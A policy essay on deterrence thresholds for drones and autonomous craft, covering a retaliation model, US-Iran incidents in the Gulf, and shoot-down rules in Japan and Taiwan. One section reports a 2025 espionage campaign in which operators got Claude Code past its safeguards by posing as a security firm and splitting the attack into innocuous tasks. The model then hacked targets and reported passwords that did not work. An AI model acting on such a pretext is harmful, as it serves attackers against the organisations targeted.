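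The best doctrine can also mean retaliating less after some warning signs. In a third example there are two signs, a clear one that is three times as likely after an attack as without one, and an ambiguous one that is equally likely either way. Without commitment, the attacker always takes its opportunity. Attacks are then so common that even the ambiguous sign probably follows one, and the defender retaliates half the time after either sign. With commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after the clear sign and never after the ambiguous one. Attacks become rarer, so the ambiguous sign is usually a false alarm and the defender loses little by ignoring it.

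Based on this, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* advises governments to commit, through declarations, treaties and standing orders, to respond more firmly than they otherwise would when an attack is clearly attributable, and less firmly when attribution is especially doubtful. Wolitzky, a co-author, warns in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a blind commitment to retaliate after every attack increases the risk of retaliating after false alarms. He and his colleagues therefore reject a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any attack from their territory. Biden's demand about gangs in Russia leaned towards that proposal.

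They also advise threatening retaliation against the adversaries it is most likely to deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones. They find that adding a more destructive option to the defender's arsenal always reduces attacks, while adding a milder one can increase them, because a defender unsure who attacked will use the mild option where it might otherwise have used the severe one. The State Department's broad range of consequences could increase attacks in this way. This risk matters less for attacks below the use of force, because few rivals believed the defender would respond to those with the severe option.

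The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is commitment, meaning that the defender will do what it announced. In practice, a published doctrine binds a government only in part, as Biden's list did, and the authors suggest backing it with penalties for commanders who depart from it. The second is that attackers never hit back after retaliation, so the model includes the risk of escalation only as part of the harm of punishing the innocent. Both assumptions make an announced threat look better than it is likely to be in practice. The authors match their mechanism to real cases but have not tested it statistically.

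### Malfunction as an alibi

The one-attacker example applies easily to the boat that rammed B's ship. The attack is a deliberate ramming, and the false alarm is a genuine steering fault.

Suppose state A's autonomous boat rams state B's ship, and A blames faulty software. The equivalent of an incriminating snippet of code in a cyberattack would be something like a recovered log containing an order to ram. If B is known to find such logs after a quarter of deliberate rammings, then finding none makes A's explanation more believable. Improving B's forensics could therefore make A more willing to ram. To counter this, B should commit to a firm response when the evidence is clear and say in advance what it will count as clear. For example, a boat that changes course three times to follow the ship is stronger evidence of intent than one that hits it in a straight line. B should announce a mild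 response for doubtful cases.

The frequency of real faults also affects the attack rate. In the first version of the example, a false alarm appears in a quarter of quiet periods. If that fell to an eighth, the attack rate would, by the same arithmetic, drop from one in four to one in seven, because blaming a fault is less believable when machines rarely fail. B therefore has its own interest in A's boats being well tested.

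The model also fits this case poorly in other ways. In the model, a false alarm harms nobody until the defender retaliates, but a genuine steering fault has already injured two sailors. B can reasonably want compensation or a penalty for carelessness. The model includes neither, and its attackers choose only whether to attack, not how carefully to build their machines. A policy that ignored doubtful cases would leave A free to send out badly tested boats.

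A also controls much of the evidence. It can edit its control logs or refuse to hand them over, whereas North Korea cannot stop American analysts from examining American computers. A rule placing the burden of proof on the owner may therefore suit incidents involving autonomous boats better than cyberattacks.

The argument that aggressors embolden one another mostly doesn't apply when a boat carries its owner's markings. It does apply if a third state could have hacked the boat, or if several states fly similar unmarked drones over the same coast. B also has an advantage that the model omits, because it can watch for repeated incidents. For example, a steering fault beside a patrol ship is no longer a believable explanation the fifth time it happens in a month.

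### An espionage campaign run by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed a hacking campaign carried out mostly by software. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out programming tasks by itself, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

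The operators chose the targets and built a system around the model. They falsely told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces that would let others check its account.

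Intent was not in much doubt here, since people picked the targets. It would be harder to judge if an agent strayed from its instructions into a network its owner never meant to touch, or if the owner claimed that it had. Evidence might be easier to get than with a boat. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's provider has a record of its instructions, out of the attacker's reach. But an attacker could avoid leaving this record by running an openly available model on its own computers. A government that relied on such records would also depend on a private company, often a foreign one, to meet its standard of proof.

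No government, including that of the United States, appears to have publicly attributed the campaign to China, or to have imposed sanctions or brought charges over it. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. The US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify and held a hearing on 17 December.

The use of AI is probably not the reason. Governments spy on each other and have rarely retaliated heavily for theft of information alone, which none of the published doctrines clearly covers. Washington was also protecting a trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached at the end of October. The Financial Times reported in December that the administration had shelved plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security for a separate, much larger campaign against American telephone companies. The White House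 promised to "unveil and embarrass online espionage" in its cyber strategy the following March but did not mention the campaign.

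## The Persian Gulf: a line drawn at American deaths and a published 100-metre distance

Iran and the United States have been shooting at, seizing and losing uncrewed craft around the Persian Gulf for more than a decade. In 2019 and 2020, the United States tried out two different kinds of threshold there. US officials privately told Iran that one threshold was the death of an American, and the Navy announced another to every vessel in the region, a distance of 100 metres from a US warship.

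### What an American captain may do

Officers on the spot act on their rules of engagement, whatever their government announces. According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), leaders use such rules to pass guidance down to units, control the move from peace to war, and plan operations. The general American version, the standing rules of engagement, dates from 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with many passages removed, to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents.

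Under these rules every unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated, including force used to stop American forces from doing their job. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, though "imminent" need not mean immediate. A commander at any level may make that judgement from the facts known at the time.

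If there is time, the commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The force used may be heavier than the attacker's but should not last longer or spread wider than the defence requires. Under a separate provision, once a senior authority declares a force hostile, American units may engage it whatever it is doing.

The word "intent" is slightly misleading, because a captain has to infer it from behaviour. If B's patrol ship had been American, its captain could have fired on the boat for turning towards the ship and ignoring the radio, without knowing whether A had ordered a ramming or the steering had failed.

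Captains in the Gulf have misjudged the intent of both hostile and civilian aircraft. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard.

### Why the examples stay secret

The released copy's section on operations at sea includes the warning that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The department removed the examples that followed, under an exemption for military plans, weapons and operations. An official also refused to discuss the rules for shooting down drones near American bases, for fear of what hobbyists or people who meant harm would do with the answer.

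The department left the general principles unclassified, partly so that American officers could use them to agree common rules with allies. Rivals can therefore learn that a US captain may fire first without asking Washington, but not what behaviour the captain would treat as hostile. That secrecy makes it harder for a rival to stay just short of alarming a captain, but it also keeps a well-meaning rival from knowing what to avoid.

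This compromise suits crewed boats better than autonomous ones. A human helmsman who hears a ship's horn and sees a flare will usually understand that he has come too close. An engineer writing software for a patrol boat can't tell it to avoid demonstrating hostile intent. She needs a distance, a speed and a heading, details that governments prefer to keep secret.

### Defending a machine

The released rules give no general answer on whether a commander may defend an uncrewed craft as if it had people aboard. Among the factors to weigh before firing at an aircraft, they list whether it might be uncrewed, in distress or lost, but they don't explain whether the lack of a crew makes firing easier to justify. A pilot whose aircraft is lit up by an anti-aircraft radar may have the right to destroy the radar. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, asked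 whether the remote operator of an armed drone would have the same right, and left the question open.

The guidance on property at sea is more specific. A government keeps ownership of its property unless it explicitly gives it up. If foreign sailors are hauling in US government property, the American commander should first radio them to say who owns it and ask them to stop. Using force to disrupt an American recovery of specified property is a hostile act, and the commander may respond in proportion.

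International law is no clearer. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. In *Life, Liberty, and Property?* (2021), Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, examined the letters that states sent to the Security Council up to 2018 to justify using force. Whenever states cited destroyed property, they also cited a breach of territory or a risk to life. Stamper argues that destroying an uncrewed system can still be an armed attack in some circumstances. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* is more doubtful, because the International Court of Justice has held that not every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. A government that promised to use force to defend its uncrewed craft would be promising something whose legality is disputed.

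### Two American lines in 2019

In May 2019, as tension grew over American sanctions, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly promised a "swift and decisive" response to any attack by Iran or its proxies on American interests or citizens, Arab News reported. The promise covered a wide range of attacks. Senator Chris Murphy asked who would decide what counted as an Iranian proxy, and whether the term included every Shia militia in Iraq, according to the Indian news outlet Udayavani.

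Pompeo privately drew a much narrower line. According to *Pompeo warns Iran about trigger for US military action*, a Washington Post report in Gulf News from June, he had sent warnings intended for Iran's leaders that the death of even one American service member would bring a military counterattack. The report cited unnamed officials, so the line became public without becoming official policy.

Early on 20 June, within two days of that report, an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner. Stamper cites a price of $176 million. The United States said the aircraft was in international airspace, 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace.

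Trump at first offered Iran an excuse, suggesting that someone "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake. But the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that had fired the missile, called the shot a clear message to America. Another Guards commander said Iran could also have shot down a nearby American patrol plane with 35 people aboard, but had chosen not to.

Trump approved strikes that night and then called them off. He said he had learned they might kill 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead carried out cyber operations, reportedly against Iran's missile launch systems. Trump also said that a crew aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

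Iran had crossed the public line but stayed below the private one, and Washington acted on the private one. That fits with Iran knowing where the real line was but doesn't prove it, because Iran had obvious reasons not to kill 35 Americans whatever Pompeo had told it. Iran's threats may also have helped to stop the strike. In The Algemeiner's *US Sent Message to Iran After Drone Downing, Warning of Limited Strike*, Gholamreza Jalali, an Iranian official and senior Guards commander, described an American message that Washington wanted to carry out a limited operation, and Iran's reply that it would treat any operation as the start of a war. Officials on both sides had denied an earlier report of a similar message sent through Oman.

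Four weeks later the USS Boxer brought down an Iranian drone that, by Trump's account, had come within about 1,000 yards and ignored several calls to turn away. Iran denied losing one. The United States justified the action to the Security Council partly by citing Iran's shootdown of the Global Hawk.

### When an American died

On 27 December 2019 rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in Iraq and killed Nawres Hamid, an American contractor working as an interpreter. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Iraqi militia. Two days later American aircraft struck five of the militia's sites and killed at least 25 people. Protesters then attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who directed Iran's allied militias.

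Hamid was not a service member, so Washington applied its private line more widely than Pompeo had reportedly drawn it. Its response also went far beyond a single counterattack. Officials didn't present Soleimani's killing simply as a punishment for Hamid's death. In interviews reproduced in *Part 4*, a compilation by the US Institute of Peace (USIP), Pompeo justified it by saying that Soleimani was plotting to kill more Americans. Stamper notes that the letter to the Security Council after the Boxer incident had called the loss of the Global Hawk one of a series of "escalating hostile acts". The letter after Soleimani's death, when Washington had a killing to justify, called the same loss an armed attack.

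Trump then threatened to hit 52 sites in Iran, some of them culturally important, if Iran retaliated against Americans or American assets. KGOU, an Oklahoma public radio station, reported that Pompeo and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, promised, when asked, that American forces would obey the laws of war. On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops, after warning the Iraqi government. Nobody died, and Trump answered with sanctions. That night Iranian air defences, on alert for an American reprisal, mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people aboard.

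Later attacks in the region fit the same pattern fairly well.

| Attack | Americans killed | American response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019: Iran shoots down the Global Hawk | 0 | Cyber operations |
| September 2019: drones and missiles halve Saudi oil output; Washington blames Iran | 0 | Sanctions, extra troops for Saudi Arabia |
| December 2019: rockets near Kirkuk | 1 | Strikes on five sites, then Soleimani's killing |
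| January 2020: Iranian missiles at two bases in Iraq | 0, with more than 100 brain injuries | Sanctions |
| March 2020: rockets at Camp Taji, Iraq | 2 | Strikes on five militia depots |
| March 2023: drone attack in north-east Syria | 1 | Air strikes the same night |
| January 2024: drone attack on Tower 22, a base in Jordan | 3 | Strikes on more than 85 targets |

The line was never exact. Joe Biden ordered strikes on militia sites in June 2021 after drone attacks that had killed no Americans, and the United States carried out several rounds of smaller strikes before the deaths at Tower 22. But it responded militarily to every death in the table, and often did not act on its threats about "interests" and "assets". Iran's allies frequently attacked without crossing the line, making more than 150 attacks on American forces in Iraq and Syria in the three months before Tower 22.

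### What officers did about an empty aircraft

Trump's reasoning in June 2019 was close to that of the officers in wargames that Lin-Greenberg had begun running before the Global Hawk was lost. In those games, only the teams that lost a crewed plane recommended strikes. The players acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre, and about half had worked in air defence or with drones. In the scenario, Katunia, a country in a border dispute with an American ally, shot down the aircraft, and the wreckage fell on its territory.

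The players who lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one asked, and another wanted to send Katunia a bill. They still thought doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another proposed sanctions, fighter escorts for later drones, and a warning that the next attack would bring a strike. The others preferred a show of force or a higher state of alert. None would accept a serious risk to recover the wreck.

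The crewed-plane teams were angrier, but not reckless. One team argued over whether to strike a whole company of missile launchers and decided to strike only the type of launcher that had fired, using an aircraft that would stay in friendly airspace. Two teams sent troops into Katunia to bring back the dead.

Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued. Washington might therefore retaliate even when no American has died, despite drawing its line at American deaths. If Iran had shot down the patrol plane and everyone aboard had survived, it would not have crossed the private line, but American officers would probably still have wanted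 to retaliate.

Besides having few teams, the games used only American players, who responded to a script instead of a live opponent, and each team faced only one loss. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. In a separate wargame, he found that people are more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds real cases of restraint between Israel and Syria, India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas.

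### A hundred metres

On 15 April 2020, eleven Revolutionary Guards boats spent about an hour circling American ships in the northern Gulf. By the US Navy's account, one came within ten yards of a Coast Guard cutter's bow. The United States and Iran had no agreement like the 1972 one between the United States and the Soviet Union on how their ships should behave near each other. A week later Trump wrote that he had told the Navy to "shoot down and destroy" Iranian gunboats that harassed its ships.

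The Navy's notice to mariners, published in May, was more carefully worded. According to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*, it "advised" all vessels in the region to stay at least 100 metres from American warships in international waters. Armed vessels that came closer "may be interpreted as a threat and subject to lawful defensive measures". The stated aims included reducing ambiguity and the chance of miscalculation.

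The notice gave an exact distance but left the consequence vague. Crisis Group (2020) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson called it a "bright-line rule" that would remove any claim of confusion. But a captain who let an armed boat pass at 80 metres would not have broken a promise, because the Navy had written only "may". According to Navy Times, captains usually turned away, sounded the horn, sent up flares and fired warning shots before firing at a boat. The newspaper adds that naming a distance was new for the Navy, although similar 100-yard zones had protected its ships in American waters since soon after the September 2001 attacks.

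An official told Reuters that the Navy's rules of engagement had not changed, in a report Maritime Professional ran as *US Tells Gulf Mariners to Stay Clear of Its Warships* (2020). The Media Line's *US Reiterates Warning to Stay Away from its Warships in Gulf* also treats the warning as existing policy. So the Navy had published one number from rules it otherwise kept secret, and it gave up little by doing so.

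It is hard to show that the published distance changed Iran's behaviour. The Navy counted 23 "unsafe or unprofessional" encounters with Iranian vessels in 2015, 35 in 2016 and 14 in 2017. Such encounters nearly stopped in 2018 and 2019, before the distance was published. After the notice, the Navy reported none for almost eleven months. They resumed in April 2021, when an Iranian ship cut across a Coast Guard cutter's bow at 70 yards. Three weeks later, Iranian boats came within 68 yards of an American patrol ship, which fired warning shots. In June 2022, an Iranian boat headed straight for another patrol ship and passed within 50 yards, and the ship fired a warning flare.

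The quiet period after the notice was shorter than the one before it, and Iran had other reasons for caution in 2020, soon after Soleimani's death. In the three later cases, armed vessels came within the published 100 metres and the Americans responded with the warnings they would have given anyway. An Iranian captain could reasonably have concluded that coming that close would bring serious warnings rather than gunfire.

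The distance was also too short to protect a ship from an attack. A boat doing 30 knots covers 100 metres in about six and a half seconds, so a captain who feared a suicide boat would have to decide much earlier, using the secret indicators. The word "armed" was another weakness, because a boat can carry explosives without a visible gun. In January 2017 Yemen's Houthi rebels hit a Saudi frigate with a remotely steered boat full of explosives and killed two sailors. From a ship's deck, such a boat could pass for a fishing vessel.

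### Harm or distance

A death is easy to verify. Nobody disputed that Hamid had died, whereas Iran and the United States never agreed on where the Global Hawk had been. But a line drawn at deaths takes effect only after someone has been killed, and attackers have limited control over whether an attack kills anyone. The militias had fired rockets at bases in Iraq for months before one killed an American. The people who launched the fatal salvo may have acted just as they had the week before, so the American response depended partly on luck.

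An owner can program an autonomous boat to keep 200 metres from any warship, with a margin for navigation errors, but cannot guarantee that it will never kill anyone. A distance rule also gives the defender time to fire a warning flare before anyone is hurt. However, it covers only what comes close. A 100-metre rule would not have protected the Global Hawk, which Iran shot down from the ground, or the Saudi oil plants.

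A harm line also applies regardless of fault. If A's boat had drowned one of B's sailors because of a software error, B would have faced the same pressure to retaliate as if A had ordered it. In fact, the boat injured two sailors and killed nobody, so a government with Washington's 2019 line would not have been obliged to respond.

### The Gulf in 2025 and 2026

The harm line seemed to hold in June 2025. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a large American base in Qatar, but gave notice first. No American was hurt, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning. In February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone flying towards an aircraft carrier. The military described the drone's intent as "unclear", so its approach alone was enough for the Americans to fire.

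By the end of that month the two countries were at war, and most of their restraint over incidents involving machines disappeared. During a fragile ceasefire in June, American forces shot down four Iranian drones near the Strait of Hormuz and then struck radar sites, according to Hilotin's *US forces shoot down 4 Iranian drones, strike radar sites*. The National's *US shoots down Iranian drones threatening Hormuz amid fragile diplomacy* (2026) reported shoot-downs during negotiations between the two countries.

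In September Iranian state television announced that the navy had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the strait. A US military spokesman, Tim Hawkins, replied that the craft, an Anduril Dive-LD, was an old model that had malfunctioned during a survey and carried nothing secret. A breakdown is less embarrassing for an owner than a capture, and outsiders couldn't check either account. They also couldn't check the Revolutionary Guards' claim, days later, to have hit a Saildrone, a small American surveillance boat that can operate by itself. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) gives its hull number as 5838. Hawkins said only that all the command's surface drones were "fully accounted for", which doesn't rule out damage.

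That same week American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats whose crews, according to Hawkins, had tried to take a Saildrone. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026) also reports Iran's account that the targets were fishing boats and that several fishermen were missing. In August 2022, by contrast, a US patrol ship and a helicopter followed a Revolutionary Guards ship that was towing a Saildrone until the Iranians released it. Days later an Iranian frigate hauled two more aboard in the Red Sea, and American destroyers got them back the next morning without firing, though the cameras were missing.

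The drone was no more valuable in 2026, and the US military still described the technology aboard as commercially available. But by then the two countries were already killing each other's people. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's games refused to go to war over a Predator, but a government already at war can't hold back to avoid starting one.

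## Japan and Taiwan: announced rules for shooting down drones

Japan and Taiwan have both dealt with peacetime drone intrusions from China, a much stronger neighbour. Japan's government let it be known in 2013 that it would shoot down some of the drones, and Taiwan's did the same in 2022. Both governments then spent years explaining or revising what they had said.

### Japan's plan of 2013

On 9 September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew towards the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group in the East China Sea that Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. It entered Japan's air defence identification zone, where Japan asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. The zone extends far beyond Japan's national airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast.

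According to The Japan Times (2013), Prime Minister Shinzo Abe approved a plan on 11 October to shoot down foreign drones that entered Japan's airspace and ignored warnings to leave. A source close to the government described the plan to reporters nine days later and said it was meant to show that Japan would respond to violations of its sovereignty.

The threshold therefore became public through a leak, and the leaked version was simpler than the draft. UAS Vision's *Japan Defence Ministry Develops Protocol to Shoot Down UAS in Airspace Violations* reports a second condition, that the drone must also pose a serious and immediate danger to the lives and property of the Japanese public. A surveillance drone over uninhabited rocks would be unlikely to meet this condition. Defence minister Itsunori Onodera justified a separate rule for drones by saying that they might not respond to warnings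 as ordinary aircraft do.

China responded to the simpler version of Japan's rule. A defence ministry spokesman, Geng Yansheng, said on 26 October that shooting down a Chinese drone would be a severe provocation and an act of war, according to Xinhua's *Chinese drone training in line with international law, practice* (2013). Tuoi Tre News' *China coastguard ups pressure in Japan island spat* (2013) gives the softer wording "an act of war of sorts" and reports that Chinese coastguard ships went to the islands two days later. Such visits were already common, so the timing is weak evidence that the drone dispute prompted this one.

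China had now published its own threshold, with a clear trigger but an unspecified response. Opinio Juris' *Does Japan’s Pledge to Shoot Down Chinese Drones Violate International Law?* (2013) pointed out that both governments could follow international law in good faith and still end up fighting, since each considers the airspace its own.

In November China declared an air defence zone that included the islands. Geng defended it by accusing Japan of "openly making provocative remarks such as shooting down Chinese drones", the Inquirer's *China defends air defense zone, hits back at critics* reports. China had probably been preparing the zone for more than a month, in which case the drone plan was little more than an extra justification.

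### The relaxation of 2023

In February 2023, days after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Japan's defence ministry said it strongly suspected that Chinese surveillance balloons had flown over Japan in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The ruling coalition quickly approved looser rules on firing at such objects. Until then, The Japan Times (2023) reported, Japanese forces could use weapons against an intruder only in legitimate self-defence or to avoid a clear and present danger.

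Almost ten years after the 2013 plan, Japanese pilots still had no general authority to shoot down a drone for ignoring warnings. China had threatened war over the plan, but Japan does not seem to have adopted the rule as headlines described it.

The new rule lets Japanese forces fire to keep air traffic safe and to protect people and property on the ground. The news agency Kyodo reported that the defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, confirmed that it covers drones as well as balloons. The trade website cUAS Hub describes a written reply from June 2025 in which the government told a member of parliament that the forces may fire on an uncrewed aircraft even if it doesn't immediately threaten human life. This reads more like a restatement of the 2023 rule, although the website calls it a new policy.

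### What followed near Japan

Japan does not appear to have fired at a foreign drone or balloon under any version of its rules. The closest it came to a test was on 18 May 2017, when a small drone flew from a Chinese coastguard ship over Japan's territorial waters at the Senkakus. Japan scrambled F-15 fighters and protested. China's foreign ministry said a media organisation had been filming. The incident did not escalate, which suggests that neither government meant its 2013 statements to cover camera drones.

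Larger Chinese military drones now regularly fly near Japan, many of them through the gap between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island. As far as the public record shows, they have stayed in international airspace. Japan's defence ministry counted 415 scrambles against Chinese aircraft in the year to March 2014, 851 in the year to March 2017 and 464 in the year to March 2025. Most of those scrambles were against crewed aircraft, so the totals cannot show whether the drone rule had any effect.

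China's clearest recent violations of Japanese airspace were by crewed aircraft. A Y-9 intelligence aircraft entered it off Nagasaki for about two minutes in August 2024, and a helicopter from a coastguard ship spent about 15 minutes in the Senkakus' airspace in May 2025. Two flights are weak evidence that the drone rule pushed China towards aircraft Japan had not threatened to shoot down, especially as the helicopter took off after a Japanese civilian plane had approached the islands.

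The 2013 plan may have deterred China, but no Chinese military drone is known to have entered Japanese airspace before it either. China also had a stronger reason for caution than any rule about drones, because the United States has said that its defence treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus. China did press its claim at sea, where its government ships sailed in the waters just outside the islands' territorial sea on 232 days in 2013 and 355 days in 2024.

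### Four steps on Kinmen

Taiwan has had to deal with far more drones than Japan. It governs several island groups close to the Chinese coast. The best known is Kinmen (the Quemoy of the 1954 crisis), a few miles from the Chinese city of Xiamen. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei on 2 August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan, and small drones began to appear over the outlying islands. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2022) reported seven flights into the Kinmen area on the evening of 5 August. Kinmen Defense Command (2022) said the garrison fired a warning flare when another drone flew over on 9 August.

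On 16 August soldiers on Erdan, an islet off Kinmen, threw stones at a drone that was filming them. The video spread on Chinese social media and embarrassed the army. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, later traced the troops' hesitation to changes in their orders. The defence ministry's procedure had allowed them to shoot drones down since December 2016, but during the August tension the ministry restricted them to flares to avoid starting a war. Soon afterwards it again allowed them to fire light weapons. The Control Yuan accepted that the reversals had military reasons but concluded that they had damaged public morale.

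On 28 August the Kinmen command published its procedure, which RFA's *Taiwan threatens to shoot down Chinese drones following further incursions* quotes as "firing warning flares, reporting the incursion, expelling the drone, and ultimately shooting it down". ECCT's *Army publishes response process to drone intrusions* said it was unclear whether the steps were new. Given the Control Yuan's findings, the army had probably just reinstated an old rule and was announcing it for the first time.

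The army used the procedure almost at once. Chen and Chung report that on 30 August soldiers on three islets fired live rounds to drive drones away, where previously they had used only flares. Reuters reported in *Taiwan shoots down drone for first time off Chinese coast* that on 1 September troops on Shiyu, also called Lion Islet, shot down a civilian drone, the first time Taiwan's military had done so.

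China did not retaliate. Diplomatic observers told Lawrence Chung of the South China Morning Post that the drone's civilian status had reduced the risk of escalation. Beijing had earlier dismissed complaints about the flights by saying that the drones were over China's own territory, so it had little basis for claiming that Taiwan had attacked another country.

More drones came the next day and flew back, according to Taipei Times' *Premier Su backs drone takedown*, and Kinmen Defense Command (2022) said a patrol found food in rubbish bags that drones had apparently dropped. In a later release, the command said soldiers used jamming guns and defensive fire on a single drone on 12 September, and it left quickly.

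### A minister redefines "first strike"

Taiwan had long said that it would not strike first. In September 2020 the defence ministry defined this as a right of self-defence. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2020) criticised the definition because pilots would have to wait for a Chinese aircraft to fire and then get the minister's permission before firing back.

On 5 October 2022 a legislator asked Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, whether Taiwan had a red line for Chinese incursions. Chiu said that entering Taiwan's airspace would now count as a first strike. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that he said "yes" when asked whether this applied to any kind of Chinese aircraft, but did not explain what the response would be. Taiwan News added that Chiu included drones and that the airspace extends 12 nautical miles from the coast.

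Taken literally, this was close to the worst kind of threshold for a state to announce, because Chinese civilian drones had been crossing it for two months. On 11 October Chiu specified that he meant military drones, Taiwan News reported. The next day another legislator asked about the countermeasures, and Chiu said, according to the Taipei Times (2022), that the military would first lock weapons onto the drone as a warning and counterattack only if the drone ignored the warning. In an exchange broadcast by PTS, Taiwan's public television service, he agreed that a war would begin once Taiwan struck back. Taiwan might have to fight that war alone, since Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would help.

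Within a week, under questioning, the minister had turned a single line into a sequence of steps. A Taipei Times (2022) editorial soon afterwards described the policy as restraint, with warnings before any force and no shooting on sight. Chiu still held to the idea in March 2024, when he told legislators that the forces would act against Chinese military aircraft that entered the airspace, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

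### From 2023 to the flight over Pratas

Civilian drone incursions became much less common after 2022. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found that they had taken place mainly during and after that year's exercises. But the Taipei Times (2024) reported that in June 2024 a Chinese TikTok channel livestreamed a drone apparently dropping leaflets on Kinmen two days in a row, and that the county government asked the police to investigate and urged the Chinese authorities to stop such flights.

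Military drones mostly flew near Taiwan's airspace without entering it. In July 2024, one disrupted flights at the airport on the Matsu islands but stayed outside the islands' airspace. The following month, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) denied press reports that two others might have come within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's territory.

In October 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry published a revised procedure in its National Defence Report. Lawrence Chung called it the first formal statement of when troops may shoot.

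| Step | Kinmen command, August 2022 | National Defence Report, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire warning flares | Identification and monitoring |
| 2 | Report the incursion | Alert and notification |
| 3 | Expel the drone | Safety confirmation |
| 4 | Shoot it down | Defensive firing |

The later version starts with identification, which the earlier one left out, and adds a safety check before anyone fires.

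A test of Chiu's statement came on 17 January 2026, more than three years after he made it and after he had left office, when a Chinese surveillance drone entered the airspace of Pratas. Pratas is a Taiwanese island in the South China Sea, more than 400 km from Taiwan, with a small garrison and no permanent civilian residents. According to defence ministry timings in the Taipei Times (2026), the drone approached at 5:41 a.m., entered the airspace at 5:44 and left at 5:48 after radio warnings. It flew above the range of the garrison's weapons. Officials identified it as a WZ-7, a large jet-powered aircraft. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, calls this the first publicly disclosed entry into Taiwan's airspace by a Chinese military aircraft.

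Under Chiu's definition, the flight was a Chinese first strike, but Taiwan did not call it one, lock weapons on to the drone or counterattack. The ministry condemned the flight as provocative and said the forces would respond under their regulations for handling contingencies. Carol Yang of the South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese military called it routine and lawful training.

Taiwan had been more specific about Pratas. In April 2021 another minister, Lee Chung-wei, told legislators that drones entering its airspace would be shot down, according to PTS's *China Sending Drones to Fly Around Dongsha Island*. But the garrison could not have done this. Su Tzu-yun, of a government-funded defence institute in Taipei, told the Taipei Times that the Stinger missiles on Pratas reach about 4 km. He thought China was testing Taiwan's rules of engagement. The Institute for the Study of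 War (ISW, 2026), an American think tank, argues that China probably chose Pratas because it could test the response there with little risk of escalation.

Dozens of Chinese high-altitude balloons have crossed Taiwan's airspace in recent years, including 13 in the first weeks of January 2026. The Institute for the Study of War says Taiwan did not respond militarily because the balloons fly too high to intercept easily and Taiwan does not class them as military aircraft.

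### Did the rules change anything?

The strongest case for deterrence is Kinmen in September 2022. Drone incursions had continued for four weeks while soldiers fired flares or threw stones, and the incursions declined after the army started shooting. The operators were apparently civilians making videos, for whom losing a drone is a real loss. In the worked example about A's patrol boats, this corresponds to C being larger than the gain.

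However, China had announced the end of its exercises on 10 August, about three weeks before Taiwan's army began shooting. Public excitement over Pelosi's visit may have been fading by September, which could also explain the decline. The effect of the published steps is especially hard to isolate because the shooting began two days after the army announced them. A hobbyist in Xiamen who gave up in September had probably heard about the drone that was shot down, but may not have read the procedure.

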